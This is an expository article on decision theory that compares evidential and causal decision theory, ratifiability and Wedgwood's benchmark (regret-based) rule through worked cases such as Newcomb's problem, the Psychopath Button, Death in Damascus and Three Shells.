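# Regret and benchmark rules for choosing among many options when your choice has been predicted

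## Predictor problems and the case for a rule based on regret

A predictor problem is a decision in which someone has already forecast your choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. Your choice can no longer change the payoffs, but it is good evidence about them because the forecaster is usually right. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person should choose under uncertainty, have argued about such problems for more than fifty years. The two leading theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), give the same answer for most everyday choices but different answers for predictor problems.

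Regret and benchmark rules are a third approach, alongside EDT and CDT. They compare each option, in every situation you might be in, with a benchmark such as the best alternative available in that situation. Some philosophers turned to them because EDT and CDT each seem to recommend a bad option in at least one well-known case, and the standard repair, a test called ratifiability, leaves one of those cases unsolved.

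### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and you know all this.

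A few terms make the dispute easier to follow. An *option* is something you can choose, here one box or two. A *state* is a full description of everything relevant that your choice cannot affect, here which forecast the predictor made and so what the opaque box contains. V(A,K) is the value of option A in state K, which for simplicity equals the dollars you walk away with:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
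|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

P(K|A) is the probability of state K given that you choose A. With a perfect predictor, the probability that the million is there is 1 given that you take one box and 0 given that you take both. P(K) is how likely you think K is now, before you decide.

The requirement that your choice cannot affect the states rules out another way of setting out the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also gives a table with the columns "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". In that table, one box yields $1,000,000 or $0 and two boxes yield $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice is better in both columns. But once the prediction has been made, your choice determines whether it is right, so those columns are not states as defined above.

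EDT ranks options by the value you should expect given that you choose them:

EDT value of A = the sum, over all states K, of P(K|A) × V(A,K)

Taking one box scores 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000. Taking both boxes scores 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000. So a follower of EDT takes one box.

CDT uses the same formula with P(K) in place of P(K|A). Every option gets the same weights because no option can affect the state. If p is your current probability that the million is there, taking one box scores $1,000,000p. Taking both scores $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it scores exactly $1,000 more whatever p is.

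The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers go home with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this is an unusual case in which the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory (EDT) commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which you pick the act you would be most pleased to hear about, though it does nothing to cause the good outcome.

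Some people think you should take one box if the predictor is perfect, since the only payouts anyone ever sees are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists judge the choice by a different comparison: a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Causal decision theory is also compatible with a halfway position, that it may be rational to become a one-boxer if you get the chance before the prediction, even though taking one box when the time comes is still a mistake.

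When the prize is large, the two theories can conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes a game show with $10,000 behind one door and perhaps a million behind the other, where the forecasts are only 51% reliable. EDT values opening the million-dollar door alone at $510,000 and opening both at $500,000.

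This kind of problem doesn't need a predictor. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) introduces the dispute with the Smoking Lesion, a case in which Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer go together only because one condition tends to cause both. Smoking would do her no harm, and she would enjoy it. But it would also suggest that she has the condition, which counts against smoking under EDT. Most readers will probably think she may as well smoke.

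Some defenders of EDT deny that it goes wrong in these cases. They argue that by the time you choose, you have noticed which way you are leaning, so you already have any evidence the choice would have given you. The choice then adds no evidence, and EDT agrees with CDT. Gallow accepts that this can happen but not that it always does, because people don't always have access to their own beliefs and desires, and even when they do, they may not know exactly how those produce a choice.

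Opinion remains divided. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

### The Psychopath Button

If two-boxing is right, CDT looks like the theory to accept. Egan had been persuaded by this argument, but then found cases in which CDT seems to go just as badly wrong. The best known is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Should he press it?

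Egan attaches no numbers to the story. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, supplies these:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Paul already is or isn't a psychopath, and pressing doesn't change that, so the two columns are states. But pressing is almost conclusive evidence that he is one, and not pressing is almost conclusive evidence that he isn't. To simplify the calculations, Wedgwood sets the probability that Paul is a psychopath at 1 given that he presses and at 0 given that he doesn't.

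Let p be the probability Paul currently gives to being a psychopath. On CDT, pressing is worth −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p, and not pressing is worth 0, so CDT favours pressing whenever p is below 0.1. If Paul puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5%, pressing is worth +5 and CDT recommends it. But if he does press, he can be almost certain that he is a psychopath and has just killed himself. EDT recommends not pressing, because Paul should expect −90 given that he presses and 0 given that he doesn't.

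CDT's recommendation also depends on how likely Paul thinks he is to press. On these numbers he is a psychopath if and only if he presses, so p is also the probability that he will press. CDT therefore favours pressing only while Paul is more than 90% sure that he won't. If he becomes inclined enough to press that p rises above 0.1, CDT favours not pressing. In Newcomb's problem, p also changes with your leanings, but CDT always values taking two boxes at $1,000 more than taking one. The philosopher James Joyce defends CDT by asking where this kind of deliberation settles, which may not be on a single option.

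Egan argues that the same feature of CDT makes it right about the Smoking Lesion and wrong about the Button. CDT weighs every option by what you believe now, which leaves out what choosing the option would tell you. He proposes that when you have two options, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He sensibly allows that a long shot can be worth taking if the prize is big enough. Paul's prize is too small, because he has 10 to gain and 90 to lose, so pressing is a bad bet if the probability that he is a psychopath, given that he presses, is above one in ten.

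All this depends on the judgment that pressing is irrational, which can be questioned. Egan's impression, not based on a count, is that nearly everyone shares his reaction to the Button, though some people don't share it for a companion case about a would-be assassin whose brain lesion ruins her aim. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT if Newcomb's problem hasn't already done so. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT, though it grants that the act CDT recommends in the Button case seems absurd.

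Someone who is happy to take one box can stay with EDT, which also rules out pressing the button. Only people who want to take both boxes and not press, such as Wedgwood, need a new theory.

### Ratifiability

Before anyone proposed a benchmark rule, there was a simpler idea for making a theory listen to the evidence a choice provides. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher whose work is the usual starting point for EDT, suggested that you should choose only options you could stand by once you had chosen them. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that you choose it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, shortens this to "optimal if chosen" and gives an exact version. Option A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B,

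the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(A,K) ≥ the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(B,K)

Both sides use P(K|A), the probabilities of the states given that you choose A. You suppose that you have chosen A, update your beliefs about the state accordingly, and then ask whether you would rather have done B. EDT instead evaluates each option using the probabilities conditional on choosing that option.

In Newcomb's problem, the test gives the result Jeffrey wanted, which is that only two-boxing is ratifiable. If you take one box, the opaque box contains $1,000,000, and you would have got $1,001,000 by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you take both, the opaque box is empty, and you get $1,000 where taking only that box would have got you nothing, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

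Run the same test on the Button:

| Suppose that Paul... | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Would he rather switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| presses | −90 | 0 | Yes |
| doesn't press | +10 | 0 | Yes |

If he presses, he is a psychopath and wishes he hadn't. If he doesn't, he is not a psychopath and could have pressed safely. Neither option is ratifiable, so he cannot follow a rule that requires choosing a ratifiable option.

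Wedgwood denies that Paul is in a paradox where nothing he does would be rational, and this seems right, since Paul has an obvious way of not dying. Skyrms suggests that a person who can see in advance that no option is ratifiable may as well ignore the test and take whatever has the highest expected value at the moment, despite the regret. But that is CDT again, and it means pressing the button when p is below 0.1. Paul could instead toss a coin or remain undecided, since a mixture of options can be ratifiable when neither option is on its own. Skyrms warns against relying on this, because randomising might carry a penalty or a predictor might foresee the result of the toss.

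Besides sometimes selecting nothing, the ratifiability test can select a poor option. Schwarz gives an example in *Back to ratificationism?*, building on a point of Skyrms's. You may open a black box or a white box, and a near-perfect predictor has filled them. If it predicted black, the black box holds $2 and the white one a million. If it predicted white, the white box holds $1 and the black one $1,000. Whichever you open, you will wish you had opened the other, so neither choice is ratifiable. Now add the option of opening neither box and receiving one cent, with both boxes left empty if the predictor foresaw this. Opening neither is ratifiable, because if you do this the boxes are empty and a cent is better than nothing. It is the only ratifiable option, even though opening either box would almost certainly get you at least a dollar.

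### Which news should count

Ratifiability depends only on whether you would want to switch, not on how much. In the Button case, Paul loses 90 by pressing if he presses, and misses out on 10 if he doesn't. That difference in regret seems to be most of the reason for not pressing.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of evidence a choice can give you, which explains why a rule might use this evidence and still recommend taking both boxes. The first is about what the world has already provided for you, and the second is about how much good you are in a position to do. Taking one box is good evidence of the first kind, since it indicates that the million dollars is there, but it did nothing to put the money there and it forgoes $1,000. Pressing the button is bad evidence of the second kind, since it indicates that pressing makes things worse by 90. Gallow argues that EDT goes wrong by counting both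 kinds of evidence and CDT by counting neither.

Wedgwood's proposal has the same aim. He keeps the states of CDT and the probabilities P(K|A) of EDT, but replaces an option's value in a state with a measure of how the option compares with the others in that state. A million dollars that would be there whichever option you took then doesn't affect the comparison, but the 90 that Paul loses by pressing does.

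An option has only one alternative to be compared with when there are two options, but when there are three or more, a rule has to specify which alternative sets the standard. Gallow warns that choices among three or more options bring their own difficulties. The question for all of these rules is whether they can use the evidence a choice provides without favoring choices that merely bring good news.

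## Scoring an option against a benchmark

Wedgwood's rule gives each option a score, its *expected surplus*. You work out how far the option is above or below a benchmark in each state, then average those amounts using the probabilities you would have if you chose that option. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, calls the rule benchmark theory and treats it, like EDT and CDT, as a way of maximising a type of expected value.

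If b(K) is the benchmark in state K, the expected surplus of option A is

S(A) = the sum over K of P(K|A) × [V(A,K) − b(K)]

To apply the rule:

1. List the states.
2. Write down V(A,K) and P(K|A) for every option and state.
3. Set a benchmark b(K) for each state.
4. Subtract the benchmark from each option's value in that state. The result is the option's surplus there, which is negative if the option falls short.
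5. Multiply each surplus by P(K|A), add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

The list of states needs the most care. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study, who might list "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states. But studying makes passing more likely, so the student's choice affects which state comes about. The same text explains that you get EDT if you require the states to be probabilistically independent of the options, and CDT if you require them to be causally independent. Wedgwood uses causally independent states, as CDT does.

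A bad list of states can reverse the verdict. For example, you might set out Newcomb's problem with the columns "right prediction" and "wrong prediction", which are not proper states. With a benchmark halfway between the two payoffs in each column, the benchmark in the "right" column is $500,500. By this report's own arithmetic, taking one box then scores +$499,500 in that column and taking both scores −$499,500. The rule would favour one box only because the columns were wrong.

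Wedgwood leaves open whether the values V(A,K) measure how strongly you prefer the outcomes or how good they objectively are. Either way, differences in value must be comparable between states, so that a gain of 10 in one state offsets a loss of 10 in another equally likely state.

With two options, A and B, Wedgwood sets the benchmark at the midpoint of their values in each state:

b(K) = [V(A,K) + V(B,K)] / 2

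He calls the midpoint the neutral setting, though other benchmarks are possible, such as the value of the better option. He first proposed the midpoint in a draft. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, which discusses his 2013 article, gives the benchmark as the average value of all the options in the state. With two options, that average is the midpoint, so an option's surplus in a state is half the amount by which it beats the other option there.

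### Newcomb's problem and the Button

In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is in the opaque box and $500 if it isn't. Subtracting these from the payoffs gives:

| | Surplus if the million is there | Surplus if the box is empty | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | −$500 | −$500 | −$500 |
| Take both boxes | +$500 | +$500 | +$500 |

Taking both boxes scores $1,000 higher than taking one, the same margin as in CDT. The predictor's accuracy makes no difference, because each option's surplus is the same in both states. The million doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises the benchmark by as much as it raises the value of each option.

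In the Psychopath Button case, as before, pressing is worth −90 if Paul is a psychopath and +10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0 either way. The benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and +5 if he isn't.

| | Surplus if Paul is a psychopath | Surplus if he isn't | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 | −45 |
| Don't press | +45 | −5 | −5 |

The expected surpluses are calculated, as before, on the assumption that Paul is a psychopath if and only if he presses. Pressing therefore scores −45 and not pressing scores −5, so Paul should not press. It doesn't matter that both scores are negative, because the rule only compares them with each other.

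With two options and the midpoint benchmark, an option's score (its expected surplus) is half the amount by which you would expect it to beat the alternative if you chose it. So an option is ratifiable exactly when its score is zero or more. Both of Paul's options have negative scores, so he could not choose by ratifiability alone. The benchmark rule also measures how far each option falls short, and not pressing falls short by much less.

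*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* objects to the rule with a case in which pressing is worth +100 instead of +10 if Paul isn't a psychopath. Pressing still scores −45, but not pressing now scores −50, so the rule tells him to press. Yet he is virtually certain to die if he does. If that was the reason not to press in the original case, it's hard to see why a bigger prize he almost certainly won't get should change the answer.

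A defender of the rule can reply that Paul now has more to lose by not pressing, because if he doesn't press, he can be almost certain that pressing would have been safe and that he has passed up 100. Whether this is convincing depends on why pressing seemed wrong originally. If it seemed wrong because the harm from pressing was greater than the gain missed by not pressing, the same reasoning supports the new verdict. If it seemed wrong simply because pressing kills him, EDT fits that reason better, because EDT compares −90 with 0 however large the missed prize is. The objection's author isn't sure that pressing was wrong even in the original case, and thinks CDT handles it correctly.

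### Why only differences within a state should count

Wedgwood takes his main argument from a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the trouble he faces had not come in his lifetime. Gandalf replies that everyone who lives through such times wishes the same, but that they can decide only how to use "the time that is given us".

Wedgwood reads "the time that is given us" as the state you are actually in, meaning all the facts you have no power to change. If you knew which state you were in, the right choice would be whichever option was best in that state. Some states are much nicer than others, and it is natural to wish for a nice one, but you would only need to know how the options compared within your state, not how nice it was or whether other states were better.

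He then extends this to choices where you don't know the state. He suggests that you still need only the differences between the options within each state. You can compare a difference in one state with a difference in another, as when Paul weighs a loss of 90 against a gain of 10. But you shouldn't compare how good one option is in one state with how good a different option is in another.

According to Wedgwood, one-boxers make the mistake of comparing $1,000,000 in the state where the opaque box is full with $1,000 in the state where it is empty. The relevant comparisons are within each state, between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 when the box is full and between $1,000 and $0 when it is empty. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each state.

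CDT already works this way. If you add a million to the value of every option in one state, every option's CDT score rises by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Wedgwood compares this to utilitarianism with a fixed population, with each state corresponding to a group of people and its probability to the group's share of the population. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a utilitarian with a fixed population has to compare only people's gains and losses, not how well off they are overall. EDT is more like utilitarianism when your choice affects who exists, because the states' probabilities can change from one option to another.

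The Gandalf argument therefore supports CDT as much as it supports the benchmark rule. Wedgwood needs a separate argument for using P(K|A), and he gets it from an analogy with belief. Your evidence could make the sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" almost certain, but it would be irrational to believe it, because if you believed it, it would be false. He concludes that whether to believe something depends on how likely it is to be true given that you believe it. In the same way, whether to choose an option should depend on the probabilities that hold given that you choose it.

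The analogy is imperfect because believing the sentence about the rain makes it false, while pressing the button only gives Paul evidence that he is already a psychopath. A causal decision theorist can agree about the belief and still say the button is a different kind of case.

A defender of EDT can best reply by accepting what Gandalf says about a known state. If you know which state you are in, its probability is 1 whichever option you choose, and under EDT you should also take the best option in that state. The two sides disagree only when you don't know the state and your choice is evidence about it. Wedgwood agrees that you should use this evidence, since he weights the states by P(K|A). In Newcomb's problem, he therefore lets you be certain of finding the million if you take one box and of not finding it if you take both. The defender can then ask why you should use this information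 to weight the states but ignore it when estimating how rich you will be.

Richard Jeffrey would have seen no reason to ignore what your choice indicates about whether the million is there. Gallow quotes his view that preferring an act is no different in practice from preferring to hear that you will do it, "for you make the news". Wedgwood answers that you make only part of the news, since you decide how many boxes to take but not whether the million is there. His rule uses the evidence to estimate how much difference your choice makes, and the million adds the same amount to both options.

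This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think that reasons for a choice must come from the difference it makes. Someone who thinks that expecting to end up richer is reason enough can reject it. The argument explains why a two-boxer might think taking one box is wrong, but doesn't prove that it is. Also, not all the examples count against EDT. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT but that other cases, described by Arif Ahmed, support EDT. He proposes a new theory to deal with both.

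### How the rule relates to EDT and CDT

Multiplying out the formula for expected surplus splits it into two parts:

S(A) = [the sum over K of P(K|A) × V(A,K)] − [the sum over K of P(K|A) × b(K)]

**An option's expected surplus is therefore its EDT value (the part before the minus sign) minus the benchmark you should expect given that you choose it (the part after).** In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has an EDT value of $1,000,000 and an expected benchmark of $1,000,500, so its expected surplus is −$500. Taking both has an EDT value of $1,000 and an expected benchmark of $500, so its expected surplus is +$500. One-boxing is better news, but subtracting the benchmark removes the part of that news that is about the state.

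**If the benchmark is the same in every state, the rule ranks options as EDT does.** Call the constant benchmark c. The probabilities P(K|A) add up to 1 for every option, so

S(A) = EDT value of A − c

Subtracting a benchmark that is the same in every state lowers every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. With a benchmark of $500,000 in both states of Newcomb's problem, for example, taking one box scores +$500,000 and taking both scores −$499,000.

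The example with $500,000 contradicts the claim in Wedgwood's draft that if one of two options is better in every state, the rule will favour it wherever the benchmark lies. The claim is true if the benchmark in each state lies between the values of the two options, as the midpoint does, because the better option then never has a negative surplus and the worse option never has a positive one.

**If the states are independent of your choice, the rule ranks options as CDT does, whatever benchmark you use.** Independence here means that P(K|A) equals P(K) for every option. The formula becomes

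S(A) = CDT value of A − the sum over K of P(K) × b(K)

The amount subtracted doesn't depend on A, so every option again loses the same amount. Suppose you are deciding whether to take an umbrella and there is a 30% chance of rain. Taking it is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The CDT values are 7.4 for taking it and 7 for leaving it. With midpoint benchmarks of 3 and 9, the expected benchmark is 7.2 for both options, so taking the umbrella scores +0.2 and leaving it scores −0.2. Taking it is better by 0.4 on either theory.

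EDT gives the same ranking here because its probabilities match CDT's. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, cites Wedgwood's published article for one instance of this result: if the benchmark is the best option in each state and the probabilities don't depend on the choice, the rule always agrees with ordinary expected utility theory. Adopting a benchmark rule therefore matters only when your choice is evidence about the state, which it isn't in most everyday decisions.

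### Death in Damascus

Death in Damascus is a case where your choice is evidence about the state and CDT has trouble settling on an answer. You must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted where you will go and is waiting in the city he predicted. You die if you go to that city and live if you go to the other. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the original version. In Gallow's unequal version, Death tends to guess Damascus. There is a 60% chance that he is in Aleppo if you go there, and a 90% chance that he is in Damascus if you go there. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0.

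Whichever city Death is in, one option is worth 10 and the other 0, so the midpoint benchmark is 5 in both states. Each option has a surplus of −5 if it leads to Death and +5 if it doesn't:

S(Aleppo) = 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1

S(Damascus) = 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4

The rule favours Aleppo. Gallow reaches the same verdict using the full difference between the options instead of half of it, so his figures are −2 for Aleppo and −8 for Damascus. Neither city is ratifiable, because wherever you go, you should expect the other would have been safer. But your chance of surviving is 40% if you go to Aleppo and only 10% if you go to Damascus.

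What CDT recommends depends on what you expect to do. Let a be the probability you currently give to going to Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is worth 9 − 5a and going to Damascus is worth 1 + 5a, so CDT favours Aleppo if a is below 0.8 and Damascus if it is above 0.8. If you start out undecided, CDT recommends Aleppo. Once you become confident that you will go there, it recommends Damascus, and once you become confident that you will go to Damascus, it recommends Aleppo again.

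Gallow objects that this is predictable, because you know before you decide that choosing Aleppo will be evidence that Death is in Aleppo. He thinks a theory of rational choice should take such information into account from the start. This is a better argument for using P(K|A) than the analogy with belief, because it requires only that you can foresee what your choice will be evidence of, not that your choice affects the state.

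Some causal decision theorists reply that you should keep deliberating until a reaches 0.8, where both cities are worth 5. You could then go to Aleppo with probability 0.8 and to Damascus with probability 0.2, or perhaps pick either one. That removes the instability, but if you may pick either, you may go to Damascus, even though you should expect that to be much more dangerous.

Gallow also describes a pleasant version of the case in which a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she predicted you would go, with the same probabilities. Going to Aleppo now has an expected surplus of +1 and going to Damascus +4. Both options are ratifiable, and the rule favours Damascus because you are more likely to find cake if you go there. CDT favours Aleppo if you start out more than 80% sure that you will go there. Gallow finds this odd because you could simply form the intention to go to Damascus,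 and CDT would then favour Damascus.

These two cases are evidence against CDT, but they don't show that the benchmark rule is better than EDT. The benchmark is 5 in every state, so the rule and EDT have to agree. To prefer the rule to both theories, you still need to think that two-boxing is right.

### The midpoint rule and even odds

With two options, the midpoint rule always agrees with CDT for someone who thinks each option equally likely. The calculation is this reference's own. Let D(K) be the amount by which A beats B in state K, so that D(K) = V(A,K) − V(B,K). With the midpoint benchmark, A's surplus in each state is half of D(K), and B's is minus half of D(K). Therefore

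S(A) − S(B) = the sum over K of [½P(K|A) + ½P(K|B)] × D(K)

If someone gives A and B a probability of one half each, their probability for state K is ½P(K|A) + ½P(K|B), the expression in the square brackets. The right-hand side is then also the amount by which CDT would favour A over B for that person, so the two theories agree about which option is better and by how much.

You can check this against the earlier cases. If Paul thinks he is equally likely to press or not, CDT values pressing at ½ × (−90) + ½ × 10 = −40 and not pressing at 0. The midpoint rule scores them at −45 and −5, also a gap of 40. If a is 0.5 in Death in Damascus, CDT values Aleppo at 6.5 and Damascus at 3.5, and the midpoint rule scores them at −1 and −4, so both gaps are 3. In the version of the Button with a prize of 100, the midpoint rule and CDT at even odds both favour pressing by 5.

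The rule therefore ranks the options differently from CDT only when you lean towards one option strongly enough to change what CDT favours. This happens when Paul is more than 90% sure that he won't press, or when the traveller is more than 80% sure of going to Aleppo. The midpoint rule avoids CDT's instability because it gives the evidence from each option the same weight, however likely you are to choose it.

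This doesn't mean you have to believe the options are equally likely. The rule gives the same answer even if you are almost certain what you will do. But a critic can fairly ask why the evidence from each option should get equal weight. The Gandalf argument is a reason to compare options within a state, and it leaves open where between their values the benchmark should lie. Moving the benchmark has the same effect as changing the odds. If you set it at the value of not pressing, for instance, the rule ranks Paul's options as CDT would if he were certain he would press.

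## Choosing the benchmark value

With two options, the midpoint is an obvious benchmark because it treats both alike. With three or more, there are several ways to set the benchmark, and they can favour different options. The table gives five, where n is the number of options and P(B) is how likely you think you are to choose option B.

| Benchmark | b(K) | What a surplus measures |
|---|---|---|
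| Best value | the highest V(B,K) of any option B | how far you fall short of the best option (regret, with a minus sign) |
| Worst value | the lowest V(B,K) of any option B | how far you beat the worst option (relief) |
| Plain average | the sum over B of V(B,K), divided by n | how far you beat a typical option |
| Choice-weighted average | the sum over B of P(B) × V(B,K) | how far you beat what you expect yourself to do |
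| Counterfactual | V(N,K), where N is a specified alternative, such as taking nothing | how much difference you make compared with N |

Wedgwood considers the best value, the worst value and the plain average as benchmarks. The choice-weighted average and the counterfactual benchmark are natural alternatives, and the calculations for them below are original to this report. Which of the five you use matters only when your choice is evidence about the state, because otherwise they all agree with CDT.

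### Regret and relief

If the benchmark is the best value in each state, no surplus is above zero, and the option with the smallest expected regret scores highest. Wedgwood credits this notion of regret to a 1982 paper by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. This benchmark fits the Gandalf argument well, because if you are trying to do as well as you can in your actual state, the distance from the best option there is a natural measure of your mistake. It also gives the verdicts Wedgwood wants in the two main cases. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a regret of $1,000 and two-boxing has none. In the Button case, pressing has a regret of 90 and not pressing has 10.

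Relief is how much better an option does than the worst option available. The idea is that an option deserves credit for what it saves you from, so the best choice is the one with the highest expected relief. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has a relief of $1,000 and one-boxing has none.

Wedgwood thinks both benchmarks are too extreme, because each leaves out half of the comparison. Relief measures how much better an option is than the worst one, so the worst option gets 0 no matter how far it falls short of the others. If Paul presses the button, he is a psychopath and pressing is the worse option, so its relief is 0. If he doesn't press, he isn't a psychopath and not pressing is the worse option, so its relief is also 0. The two options tie, even though pressing falls short by 90 and not pressing by 10.

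Regret has the opposite fault. It penalizes an option for falling short of the best, but gives the best option no credit for how far it beats the others. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes a case that shows this in *More decision theory stuff* (2025), though he doesn't use it against regret. You can take one of two opaque boxes, A or B, and a nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in the one it expected you to take. Taking A costs $10 and taking B is free.

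Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If you take A, you end up with $90, and B would have given you nothing. If you take B, you end up with $100, and A would have cost you $10. Whichever you take is the best option in its state, so both have a regret of 0 and the rule ranks them equally. But you will get the $100 whichever you take, so, as Pruss says, there is no point in paying a fee.

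The midpoint avoids both faults. With two options, the surplus over the midpoint is half of the relief minus half of the regret, so it counts how far an option beats the other and how far it falls short. In the fee case it gives A 45 and B 55.

### The plain average and Three Shells

The plain average is the obvious way to extend the midpoint to more than two options. Like the midpoint, it raises an option's score when that option does better than the alternatives and lowers the score when it does worse.

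Three Shells is a case where the average and regret disagree. Gallow takes it from a 1984 book by Skyrms. There are three shells, F, G and H, and you may open one. F always has $1 under it. What is under G and H depends on which shell a perfect predictor expected you to open:

| | F predicted | G predicted | H predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Open G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Open H | $0 | $10 | $9 |
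| Best value | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| Plain average | $0.33 | $6.67 | $6.67 |

If you open F, the predictor foresaw it and the other shells are empty, so you get the best value available. If you open G, you get $9 and could have had $10 from H. The position is the same with G and H swapped. This reference's arithmetic gives these scores:

| Benchmark | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value (regret) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
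| Worst value (relief) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Plain average | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Regret favours the sure dollar, while relief and the average favour either of the $9 shells.

The case for the dollar is that F is the only ratifiable option, meaning the only one you can stand by once you have decided on it. If you decide to open G, you can be certain that H has more under it, and vice versa. Schwarz describes a rule that picks the ratifiable option with the highest expected value, which here is F.

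With a perfect predictor, minimising regret always leads to a ratifiable option if there is one. Once you choose an option, you know exactly which state you are in. The option has no regret if it is the best in that state, which is also the condition for being ratifiable, and some regret otherwise. The regret rule therefore has the same problem as ratifiability in the earlier case of the black and white boxes, where it favours taking one cent.

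The simplest case for G or H is that you get $9 instead of $1. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can accept this argument, even though one-boxers say something similar about the million. A one-boxer gets $1,000 less than two-boxing would have yielded in the same state, whereas someone who opens G gets $8 more than opening F would have yielded in the same state. So the argument for G doesn't depend on counting good news about the state. Gallow, who is a two-boxer, ranks F last.

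Pruss gives another argument for a similar case in the comments under his post. Here it is with the numbers changed to suit Three Shells. Suppose that whenever G or H is predicted, there is $9 under G and $8 under H. No payoff from G or H is higher than before, and F still pays $1. If F was the right choice originally, it should still be right now that the alternatives are worse. But G is now ratifiable too, since if you open it you get $9 and H would have given you only $8. A certain $9 is surely better than a certain $1 when you could stand by either choice. So F wasn't the right choice originally.

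A defender of ratifiability can reject the step from the old case to the new one by saying that opening G was wrong because H had more money under it, and that lowering the amount under H removes that problem. This reply is consistent, but H had only $1 more than G, and opening F to avoid the problem costs $8. The regret rule also does badly in the new case, because F and G both have a regret of 0, so it ranks $1 and $9 equally. With the average as the benchmark, F scores 0.67 and G scores 3.

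The $9 shells seem right, then, which favours the average over regret. But the average fails elsewhere. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives a case with a red button and a green button. You can press either one or neither, and so can your duplicate twin in another room, who you are confident will do the same as you. Your payoffs are:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
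|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Plain average | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

If we treat the match with your twin as certain, pressing red gets you $10, which is $5 above the average in that state. Pressing green gets you $5, which equals the average in that state. Pressing neither gets you $0, but the average in that state is −$10, so the rule favours pressing neither because its payoff is $10 above the average.

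This is a bad recommendation. Red pays the most and is the only ratifiable option. If you press neither, you can be sure that red would have given you $10. Pressing neither scores high only because green would have cost you $40 in the same state, but doing better than green would have done doesn't make you any better off. Relief has the same flaw and gives pressing neither a score of 40. Regret correctly ranks red first, with scores of 0 for red, −5 for green and −10 for neither.

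Regret gives the right answer about the buttons but the wrong one about the shells, and the average does the reverse. Because regret compares an option only with the best alternative, it doesn't reflect how much better G is than F. The average includes every alternative, even those you had no reason to choose, so it can give you credit for avoiding them.

### Weighting options by how likely you are to choose them

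One response is to give less weight to options you are unlikely to take. Wedgwood sees no point in seriously considering an option you already know you will never choose, and suggests leaving such options out of the benchmark. The choice-weighted average does this gradually, so an option you think you have a 1% chance of choosing contributes 1% of its value. The average also has a natural meaning. It is what you would expect to get in a given state if your present guess about your choice had no bearing on which state it was.

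In the button case this removes the problem with the −$40, provided you are unlikely to press green. Red scores higher than neither whenever the probability you give to pressing green is below 2/9, or about 22%. But a different problem appears once you become sure of what you will do:

| You are sure you will press | Red scores | Green scores | Neither scores | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
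| Red | 0 | 5 | −10 | Green |
| Green | 5 | 0 | 40 | Neither |
| Neither | 10 | −5 | 0 | Red |

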